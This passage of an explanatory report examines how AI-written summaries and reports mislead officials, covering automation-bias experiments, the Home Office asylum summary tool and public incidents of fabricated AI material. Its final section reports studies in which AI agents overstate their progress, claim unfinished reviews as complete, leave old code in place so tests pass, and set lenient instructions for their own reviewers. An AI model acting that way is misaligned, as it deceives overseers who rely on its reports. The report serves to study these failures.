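Forecasting one share price over one month is a narrow test of judgement. Everyone in a session was forecasting the same price, so hundreds of forecasts were tested against only a handful of outcomes. If Nvidia's shares had jumped, the same optimistic forecasts would have looked skilful. The finding that ChatGPT made executives more optimistic is therefore more reliable than the finding that it made them less accurate. The comparison also can't separate the harm done by ChatGPT from the benefit of talking to colleagues, who may have pointed out that the price could fall. ChatGPT was giving advice here rather than summarising a record, but the result is still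 a reason for directors not to let a private session with an AI tool replace boardroom discussion.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign in any of three experiments in the Netherlands that people were more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants.

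The civil servants may have been unusually cautious because they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The study also measured automation bias by comparison with a human expert, so someone who accepted every prediction from both sources would show none, despite never checking anything. Similarly, a director might trust an AI summary exactly as much as one by the safety engineer, which would be a mistake if only the engineer had read the log.

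People's reliance on AI changes with experience, but it doesn't simply fall as they gain more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A director who started using ChatGPT last year could therefore be more prone to automation bias than a colleague who refuses to use it.

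The road-sign task was for the general public and had a clear right answer, and it dates from before most people used AI at work. Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that politically biased models swayed people's political decisions even when the bias ran against their own party, but people who knew more about AI were slightly less affected. In the road-sign task, familiarity with AI made no difference to people's memories. Training directors in how AI works is therefore probably worth doing, but it is a weak defence by itself.

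### Noticing errors and noticing omissions

In several of these experiments, readers had no way to notice an error. The shoppers who read a falsely positive summary, for example, never saw the disappointed customer's review behind it. In two experiments people saw both the source and the summary, and the results were very different. Wang and colleagues' participants had the reviews on the screen and adjusted their ratings accordingly, while many of Sim and colleagues' participants, who had only their memory of the video, gave the summary's answer.

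People therefore seem able to correct a summary when the source is in front of them, but much less able to do so from memory. The evidence is indirect, because neither team asked participants whether they had noticed a discrepancy. Someone who remembered a stop sign might have noticed the discrepancy but trusted the summary over their own memory.

People also wanted to know more because of conflicts between sources. Among Wang and colleagues' participants, 89% felt they had enough information when the summary and the reviews agreed, and 81% did when the two disagreed. A director who reads only the summary would not see such a disagreement.

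There is hardly any evidence on how omissions affect readers. Wang and colleagues' two versions of each summary covered the same product features and differed only in the verdict. Sim and colleagues found that AI usually left out the collision, but the summaries they used to test memory had a wrong sign. They did not test whether people who had watched a pedestrian get hit would notice that a summary left this out, or would begin to remember a less serious event. Some of the shoppers' summaries may have become positive by leaving out complaints, but the researchers did not separate those from summaries that reworded the complaints.

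More encouragingly, a few participants in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment objected that a summary gave no results or figures. One took this as proof that AI had written the summary, although a human had. These participants could see the gap because summaries of research papers normally report results. The marketing and sales professionals who overlooked the missing holidays in an AI sales analysis had no such convention to check it against.

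This suggests giving board summaries fixed headings, such as "previous failures of the same equipment", because a reader would notice a blank under one. But an AI tool might fill the blank with "none reported", which would be worse than a blank if the March failure was in the log.

An experiment on omissions would not be hard to run. One group of directors could read the plant's ten-line report on the new light curtain, a second could read a summary that mentioned the late stops, and a third could read a summary that left them out. Each director would then decide whether to order the curtain for all forty factories. If 40% approved the order when the summary mentioned the late stops and 70% approved it when the summary didn't, about 42 directors in each group would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three groups would need about 126 directors in total, far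 fewer than the 777 usable responses in the Norwegian survey of board members. The researchers should also count how many directors in the third group ask for the safety results before deciding.

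## Evaluations of summarising tools in government use

Unlike experimenters, government departments have officials who read AI summaries and then make decisions that matter. The best-documented example is the use of the Asylum Case Summarisation tool at the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims. The tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who will grant or refuse protection.

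Much of the public information about the tool's everyday use comes from the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. It spent six months sending freedom-of-information requests and questioning ministers through two MPs. Its report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, calls on the Home Office to suspend the tool. The group firmly opposes the tool, but most of the error figures it cites come from the Home Office.

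### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024, in two units it chose because they were available. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers received summaries and 15 worked without them; in the second, 45 received them and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. That implies review times of about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

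The participants reported their own times, and the Home Office gave no margin of error. The comparison figure comes from 95 cases handled by at most 30 people.

Technical specialists reviewed every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Decision-makers saw only the summaries that passed, yet 23% of users were not fully confident in them. Ministers and campaigners have both repeated that percentage, but it represents only about six of the 26 people who answered the survey. Only 11 people (42%) thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave incorrect information. The official evaluation does not include this result.

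The designers left source links out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved very little time because the links were missing.

### The finding on decision quality

The Home Office concluded that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse. Reviewers had used Calibre, the department's quality-assurance system, to score a sample of decisions from both groups, and judged a similar share from each to be sound. The evaluation does not give the sample size.

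Calibre is an unreliable measure for this purpose. Tuckett (2026), the independent inspector of borders and immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 54% of decisions scored as satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' work, but some units were not doing so, and only 38% of the checks on decisions produced a satisfactory score.

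In the year that included the pilot, about half of all decisions were satisfactory. If the evaluation used the same standard, scoring all 429 logged cases would have given reviewers at least an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 16 percentage points or more, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. They scored only a sample, so they could have missed an even larger change. The pilot is good evidence that the summaries did not cause a collapse in quality, but it can't rule out a moderate decline. It also tested summaries that specialists had already screened.

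The evaluators interviewed staff to find out whether they relied on the tool too much. None of the interviewees felt that a summary had influenced their decision, or that it could, because it did not replace any stage of the process. People are poor judges of such influence. Wang and colleagues found that shoppers underestimated the effect of AI summaries on their ratings.

### The checks after rollout

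The Home Office's AI tool for summarising asylum interviews began operating on 27 April 2026. Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from freedom-of-information replies that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 with neither result. A second review covered 56 summaries, and 30 of them failed. That review doesn't account for the 19 either, because the 45 failures and the 19 add up to 64 summaries, not 56.

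The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's reading that 22% of the sample failed at the first stage and 15% at the second. The combined rate depends on which summaries went to second review. If the reviewers re-examined all 45 failures, the final rate could be as low as 15%. If they reviewed only summaries that had not failed, 75 of the 203 summaries, or 37%, failed at one stage or the other.

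All of these figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, even though the new standard is more lenient in one respect. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. In the later checks, according to Illingworth, they scored omissions of important facts but could not fail a summary for an omission alone.

In an invented case, a claimant says soldiers detained her in March and later says it was February. Near the end of the interview, she explains that she was converting dates from the Ethiopian calendar. A summary that included both dates but left out the explanation would be faithful to the interview and could pass an evaluation. But it would make her look inconsistent, which could count against her when an official decides whether to believe her.

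The Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries, based on an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate looks high, since Tuckett puts the entire queue for a first decision at about 58,500 in October 2025. A random sample of 203 summaries would also give a usable estimate of the error rate for either 7,000 or 70,000 cases, so the percentage matters less for that purpose than it seems. It still matters a great deal for protecting claimants, because in the pilot a specialist stopped the bad summaries before anyone else read them. If more than 99% of summaries now go unchecked, nearly all the bad ones will reach a caseworker.

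The time that checking takes may explain the change. To check a summary properly, a specialist has to read the transcript, which took the pilot's comparison group about 72 minutes. Checking every summary that way would take roughly three times as much time as the tool saves.

### Reading time and the duty to read everything

The Home Office's main answer to these concerns is that the tool does not decide claims. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) calls it "an aid to case working" and says decision-makers "are required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant". When the MP asked how the department keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers, Norris did not describe any check before use, but pointed to routine quality assurance, in which reviewers ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents. Arrangements for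 monitoring the tool itself were still being prepared on the day it went live.

Ministers have also cited the 23 minutes saved on reviewing transcripts as a benefit, as Norris did in March. It is not obvious how caseworkers could review transcripts a third faster if they still read everything.

The pilot did not collect the data needed to show how decision-makers saved time. The saving may be harmless. Many decision-makers conduct the interview themselves and return to the transcript before writing the decision, and the Home Office says the tool is partly meant to refamiliarise them with a case. A summary could replace some of that rereading. A reader who already knows the outline may also get through 50 pages more quickly. But decision-makers who skipped a third of the transcript would have logged the same saving.

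The inspector's report gives reasons to doubt that all staff read every page. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered one survey question, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work and 2% said quality. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot in decision letters and interviews without the department's permission, and a rule that staff must read every page is harder to enforce than a ban on ChatGPT.

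Reading the transcript is also different from checking the summary against it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify AI outputs against the source. A caseworker who reads the summary before the transcript could follow every rule and still keep the first impression the summary gave them.

The transcript itself can be incomplete. Tuckett's inspectors found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts. AI then condenses a record that, like the papers that reached Star's board, is already missing information.

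So far the time saved has not produced a visible increase in the department's output. The Open Rights Group calculated that monthly first decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. These figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, since the queue was shorter and staff turnover was high. But a saving of 23 minutes is small compared with a wait that depends on staffing, backlogs and repeat interviews.

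### The legal criticism

Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that AI wrote one. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the group commissioned from barristers, concludes that the Home Office's use of AI is likely to be unlawful. The barristers argue that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data may breach data-protection law. They also raise concerns about procedural fairness, the duty to consider effects on equality, and the government's failure to follow its own AI guidance.

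Johari (2026), a legal scholar, objects to generative models themselves because, unlike search tools, which retrieve a claimant's words, they replace those words with new text and compress culturally specific testimony into a schematic account. Johari argues that an asylum authority that builds its factual record with such a model must still meet the procedural requirements that follow from the ban on returning people to persecution.

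These are critics' arguments, not court rulings. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments that show compliance, but it has not published them. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the information regulator, ruled that the department could withhold the information requested about the pilot evaluation, partly because it concerned the formulation of government policy.

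Much of the fairness argument depends on whether caseworkers read the transcript, which contains the claimant's own words. If they rely on the summary instead, the claimant has lost the chance to correct the document used to decide the claim. Showing claimants and their lawyers the summary would help either way, because the claimant is most likely to notice a missing explanation.

A second AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, can also affect the decision by finding and summarising official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Every asylum decision-maker has had it since July 2025. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) describes its output as summaries of summaries, because the notes already condense other sources. Users in the pilot reported that 82% of queries returned sufficient information and references, which they could follow back to the sources. The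 Electronic Immigration Network reports that a minister confirmed in August that testing of this tool had stopped.

### Consult and Elsa

The UK government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations into themes, a task that is relatively tolerant of errors. In one exercise it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked a sample or concentrated on the themes. At a minute per response, they could have checked about 1,300.

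That may be enough for counting opinions. If Consult misfiles one complaint about water bills, the total barely changes, and nobody loses a right to protection. Systematic errors would still matter, as would misfiling a response with evidence that nobody else supplied. If Consult filed an engineer's warning about one reservoir with thousands of general complaints about maintenance, officials could miss it.

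In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced Elsa, an AI assistant that staff could use to summarise reports of side effects and help review clinical trial plans. The FDA promoted AI-assisted review as fast, citing a scientist who had done in minutes what used to take three days. In July, CNN reported that some employees found Elsa useful for meeting notes and emails, while others said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models, and the FDA commissioner said that staff did not have to use it.

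A few employees' accounts can't establish an error rate, and Elsa may have improved since. But a drug reviewer who has to confirm that every cited study exists, and then read it, may lose much of the time the tool saved. Both the FDA and the Home Office advertised the minutes saved on a task before outsiders could tell how much checking the output needed.

### Old models in new tools

The Home Office tool runs on GPT-4o, according to the Open Rights Group. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, so it was almost two years old when the tool reached all caseworkers. The failures among the 203 summaries are therefore weak evidence of what the best AI could do with an asylum interview in late 2026, though they are much better evidence of what caseworkers were reading.

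The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025) reports that Humphrey, the set of government tools that includes Consult, uses models from several companies and can switch between them as they improve. But claimants don't benefit from a better model until the department installs it, and the new model may leave out different facts.

### What an adequate evaluation would measure

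The Home Office could have answered most of the open questions by testing summaries of closed cases. Specialists who had not seen the summary of a case could draw up the kind of fact list that Fox and colleagues propose for clinical notes. Checking the summaries against these lists would give an omission rate, and a missing explanation about calendars would count as a failure.

To measure how the summaries affect decisions, the department could give the same cases to two officials, one with the summaries and one without, and count how often they disagree. It would also need a second pair who both work without summaries, because asylum officials disagree even when they have the same material.

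Evaluators could test whether officials read the transcripts by changing a date or deleting a period of detention in some of the summaries and counting how many officials notice. This would be a better test than interviews. Evaluators could also have the case system record how long each transcript stays open, as board portals can for board papers.

The pilot was too small to compare outcomes for most groups of claimants, so a larger one would need to cover more nationalities and types of claim. It should also follow refusals through appeal. That would have been difficult in 2025, because the Home Office had been unable to give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes since it changed its casework system. Without that data, the department could not compare the 23 minutes saved on a transcript with the time later spent dealing with a wrong refusal.

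## Incidents in which false AI-written material reached officials

An incident becomes public only if someone notices a mistake, traces it to AI and tells the public, whereas the Home Office specialists who checked 203 asylum summaries saw good ones as well as bad. The few well-documented incidents can still show what the AI produced, who passed it on, whether they disclosed its origin, which decision it affected and how the error was found.

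### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and they prepared to intercept the ship. On 18 September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it.

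The analyst worked at Special Operations Command and had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst asked a chatbot to assess this information. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out.

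That second step may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who saw the answer in a chat window would have known that it came from a chatbot. After the rewrite, it looked like the work of a trained analyst, and ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the format as one that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. If the chatbot had expressed any doubt about the cargo, the rewrite could also easily have removed it, though no published account mentions any such doubt.

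Officials checked how the report had been produced only shortly before the operation. They then discovered the chatbot's mistake and the use of AI, so the report can't have made it obvious that AI was involved. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

None of the published accounts explains why officials re-examined the intelligence. If they always do so before boarding a ship, a safeguard worked, though alarmingly late. If they did so only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

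The story depends on unnamed sources who did not all describe the same things. An extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows that four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. The next day, ynet attributed all three claims to all four sources. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, a kind of distortion researchers look for in AI summaries.

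A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a judgement about how China would have reacted. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it isn't clear whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread an item on the manifest, such as an industrial part with several uses. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool.

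The military has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the manifest originated, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times. A Defense Department official told Ornedo (2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats every day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

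Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their committee posts could give them access to classified information, but their letter cites public reports and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination". IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened, so the letter is not a second confirmation of CNN's account.

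The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable. But CNN found that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. A commander who receives a report from another unit may therefore not know what checks, if any, its author had to make.

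### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a body led by the city council, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had supported the ban, and the force's written intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

MPs on the Home Affairs Committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, how the match had got into the document. He said that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. On 12 January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct this. He had learned the previous Friday that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

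Guildford, who was answerable for the intelligence, still did not know its origin three months after his force had used it. A rule that the police must tell the safety group about their use of AI would not have helped, because he could not have disclosed something nobody had told him. For disclosure to work, the officer who used Copilot would have had to label the result, and everyone who copied it into another document would have had to keep the label.

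Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the home secretary that same week that the force had overstated the threat from Maccabi supporters and understated the threat to them. He blamed confirmation bias, since officers had looked for evidence to support the ban they wanted. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies. Others concerned disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played there in 2024, and Dutch police disputed parts of the British account.

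The group would probably have barred the supporters without Copilot's help. One past fixture was a minor part of the case for a ban, and the inspector mainly criticised how officers had selected and presented evidence. But the false match showed that nobody had checked a claim that a fixture list would have disproved in a minute. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

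### Invented references in Australia and South Africa

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or break other rules. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book Rudge had never heard of. The book did not exist, and the review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

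In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

This could mean that the work was sound and did not depend on the false references. But the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which made Rudge suspect that the original claim had not come from any particular source. Readers usually take a footnote to mean that the author read something and drew a conclusion from it. If Deloitte looked for sources after writing the conclusion, replacing the false references made the review look better supported without showing that the conclusion was right.

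*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 after journalists found that some of its references did not exist. Malatsi called unverified AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation. Because the government had published the draft for public comment, the error was found before ministers adopted the policy, though they still lost time and some credibility on AI.

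### The school in Minab

AI's role is much less clear in the US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which took place during the same war as the ship incident. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the strike killed 123 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

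The senators' letter cites reports that a targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. If so, the error may have been in the data rather than in how the system processed it. Comparing the output with the source record would not have caught such an error. Someone would have needed to see a recent picture of the building or talk to a person who knew what it was.

Human planners can also work from an old map. Whether AI contributed to the deaths depends partly on whether the speed of the process removed a check that would otherwise have happened, and outsiders can't tell this from press reports. The strike therefore should not be counted as an AI fabrication, at least until an investigation establishes more.

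### Who caught the errors

| Case | What the AI produced | Who passed it on | Was its origin disclosed? | Decision | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | A false identification of cargo | A military analyst | Apparently not | Whether to board the ship | Officials who re-examined the intelligence |
| West Midlands Police | A match that never took place | Police officers | No, and the chief constable at first denied using AI | Whether to admit away supporters | Outside scrutiny, including questions from MPs |
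| Deloitte Australia | Probably the invented references and quotation | Consultants | Only in the corrected version | How to run a welfare penalty system | An academic who knew the field |
| South Africa | Probably the invented references | The communications ministry | No | Whether to adopt a national AI policy | Journalists |

The officials who first received the documents seem to have accepted them. This fits the experiments in which readers could rarely recognise AI writing, and in which they corrected a summary when they could see its source. The safety group had the police document but apparently no reason to look up a fixture, whereas Rudge happened to know the professor's work.

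The ship case is the only one of these in which the false claim was the main reason for the action. It was also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the intelligence was secret. An academic or journalist can search a library catalogue for a book but could not have compared the ship report with intercepted communications. The public learned of the mistake only because people with inside knowledge talked to CNN.

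### Why the known cases are mostly fabrications

A suspicious reader can check a fabricated book against a catalogue or a fabricated match against a fixture list. An omission leaves nothing to look up, so only a reader who has the source record or knows the subject well is likely to notice it.

Fabrications are also easier to attribute to AI than misleading paragraphs, which plenty of human authors write. A non-existent book credited to a real professor is now a well-known sign of a language model, so journalists who find one know to ask whether AI was used. The answer is more newsworthy than a caveat that consultants left out, even if the caveat would have changed the decision.

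Fabrications can seem far more common than omissions simply because more of them become public. Suppose that in one year 500 AI-written reports mislead officials because of a fabrication and another 500 because of an omission. If 5% of the fabrications become public but only 0.2% of the omissions do, the public will hear of about 25 fabrications and one omission. Anyone who judged by the headlines would think fabrications were 25 times as common.

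Now suppose that nobody has heard of a single omission. If there were really 500, the chance that none became public would be about 37%. If there were only 50, it would be about 90%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now put about 71% on the lower one. The absence of known cases is therefore some evidence that harmful omissions are rare, but not much. For fabrications it would be far stronger, because with 500 of them and a 5% chance of exposure each, hearing of none would be almost impossible. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates of exposure.)

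The West Midlands case involved both a false statement and omissions, though people seem to have been responsible for the omissions. Checking a fixture list was enough to show that the match had never taken place. An inspector had to compare the force's advice with the intelligence it held to establish that it had played down the danger to Maccabi supporters. The force might have faced less pressure to explain the rest of its advice if it had not included the embarrassing false match.

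Investigators may not be able to do the same for a conversation with a chatbot unless someone has kept a record of it. Wilkinson describes a letter from two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, about reports that President Trump spent hours talking to the chatbot Grok in December 2025. Trump reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. If Grok left out an important risk, only someone with its answers could find out. Raskin and Garcia argue that the law on presidential records covers both the questions and the answers.

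The US National Archives advises federal agencies to keep AI results as records if officials rely on them in making decisions. But each agency decides when a use of AI has gone beyond personal convenience. An official who reads an AI summary and finds nothing alarming may not think to keep it, though an investigator would need it to find omissions.

Secrecy and embarrassment also hide fabrications. According to Israel National News, one of CNN's sources said the hallucination in the ship report was not an isolated case in the intelligence community, though one anonymous remark can't establish how often this happens. The senators asked investigators to find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, which would help if the inspectors general agree to investigate.

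Publicity can also exaggerate AI's share of the blame. If an analyst had misread the ship's manifest without a chatbot, the story would have been less novel, and CNN's sources might not have mentioned it. The known incidents therefore can't be used to compare AI's reliability with that of human analysts.

Inspectors who investigated only suspected failures would still miss most omissions. To find those, they could take a random sample of AI-assisted intelligence reports, including ones that caused no trouble, and have other analysts redo the analysis from the raw intelligence.

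## How accurately AI agents report their own work

An AI agent that carries out a task, such as reviewing a set of contracts or rewriting a program, usually ends by telling the user what it did. A manager who didn't follow the work has little other evidence of what happened, but researchers can check the report against the log of every file the agent opened and every command it ran.

### How training can reward a convincing report

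After pretraining, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the results and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people or from a second model that imitates their judgements. If p is the share of the work that is good, a the share of good work that reviewers approve and f the share of bad work that they approve, the overall approval rate is

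pa + (1 − p)f.

Training can raise the approval rate by improving the work, which raises p, or by making bad work more convincing, which raises f. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong. If reviewers start approving 65% of the wrong answers instead of 41%, the approval rate rises by 12 percentage points even though the model gives no more right answers than before.

Those two percentages come from an early experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The researchers used RLHF to train small models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, or to write programs to solve difficult coding problems. They then paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers in three minutes each, and ten students who knew Python to judge the programs in ten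 minutes each. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong work approved before RLHF | Wrong work approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers that a model of careful human judges would accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Answers that a model of chatbot users' preferences would favour | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

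Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct work barely changed. The evaluators spent as long as before on the answers and slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become lazier. Instead, the models' invented evidence had become more believable, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct work instead, the models misled people far less often and got more right, so the problem was what training rewarded.

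These models were very small by current standards, and evaluators with much more time would have caught more of the errors, though a manager may well spend less than three minutes on a status report. The models were also defending answers rather than describing their own actions. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has since blamed its o3 model's false claims about its actions on a similar cause, graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

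### Overselling on hard tasks

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how AI agents misreport their work in everyday use. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, found that the agents oversold their progress, played down problems and implied that they had finished when they hadn't. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers and said only that the task was done, although the script had reported errors.

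In another case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different design. The agent wrote new functions next to the old ones, left the program using the old ones and called this an "additive approach". The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the agent said it hadn't.

Having a second AI review the work helped, but confident write-ups often misled the reviewer. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review more lenient. Reviewers did best when Greenblatt told them which kind of cheating to look for, but a director usually couldn't tell them that.

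Greenblatt's account is one person's experience and includes no counts. Greenblatt was also pushing the models to their limits, with long unattended runs on hard tasks that were difficult to check. People who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming should see less of this, Greenblatt expected. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked how anyone could distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. The quick admissions are the best evidence of misrepresentation, because an agent that answers "no" as soon as someone asks probably had the information already, although the question may have prompted it to assess the work for the first time.

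Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard for future models as these were for Opus. Greenblatt was much more pessimistic about work on which experts disagree and no program can check the result. Strategy papers for boards and AI-produced safety assessments are closer to that kind of work than to computer programs.

### Counting false claims

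Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents' reports are misleading. They asked agents to review a set of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and to explain what the review had covered. The files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, and the researchers did nothing to obstruct the work. An agent got credit for a file if it had seen even one line unique to that file. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

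| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
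| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two of the five tasks) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Four open-weight models | 61% | 61% | 14% | 25% |

Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. At least 53% of their claims to have opened every file were therefore false, and the share would be higher if any of the 366 complete reviews were not reported as complete.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew that the remaining files still needed review.

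The 80% rate is not a reliable estimate for everyday work. The researchers used only five tasks and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Claude look worse than its rivals.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. That figure includes long reports with only one unsupported claim, and an unsupported claim may still be true.

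Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated success. Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user. One agent said its repair ensured that a database's tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. An executive reading about the repair on a dashboard couldn't have tested it this way.

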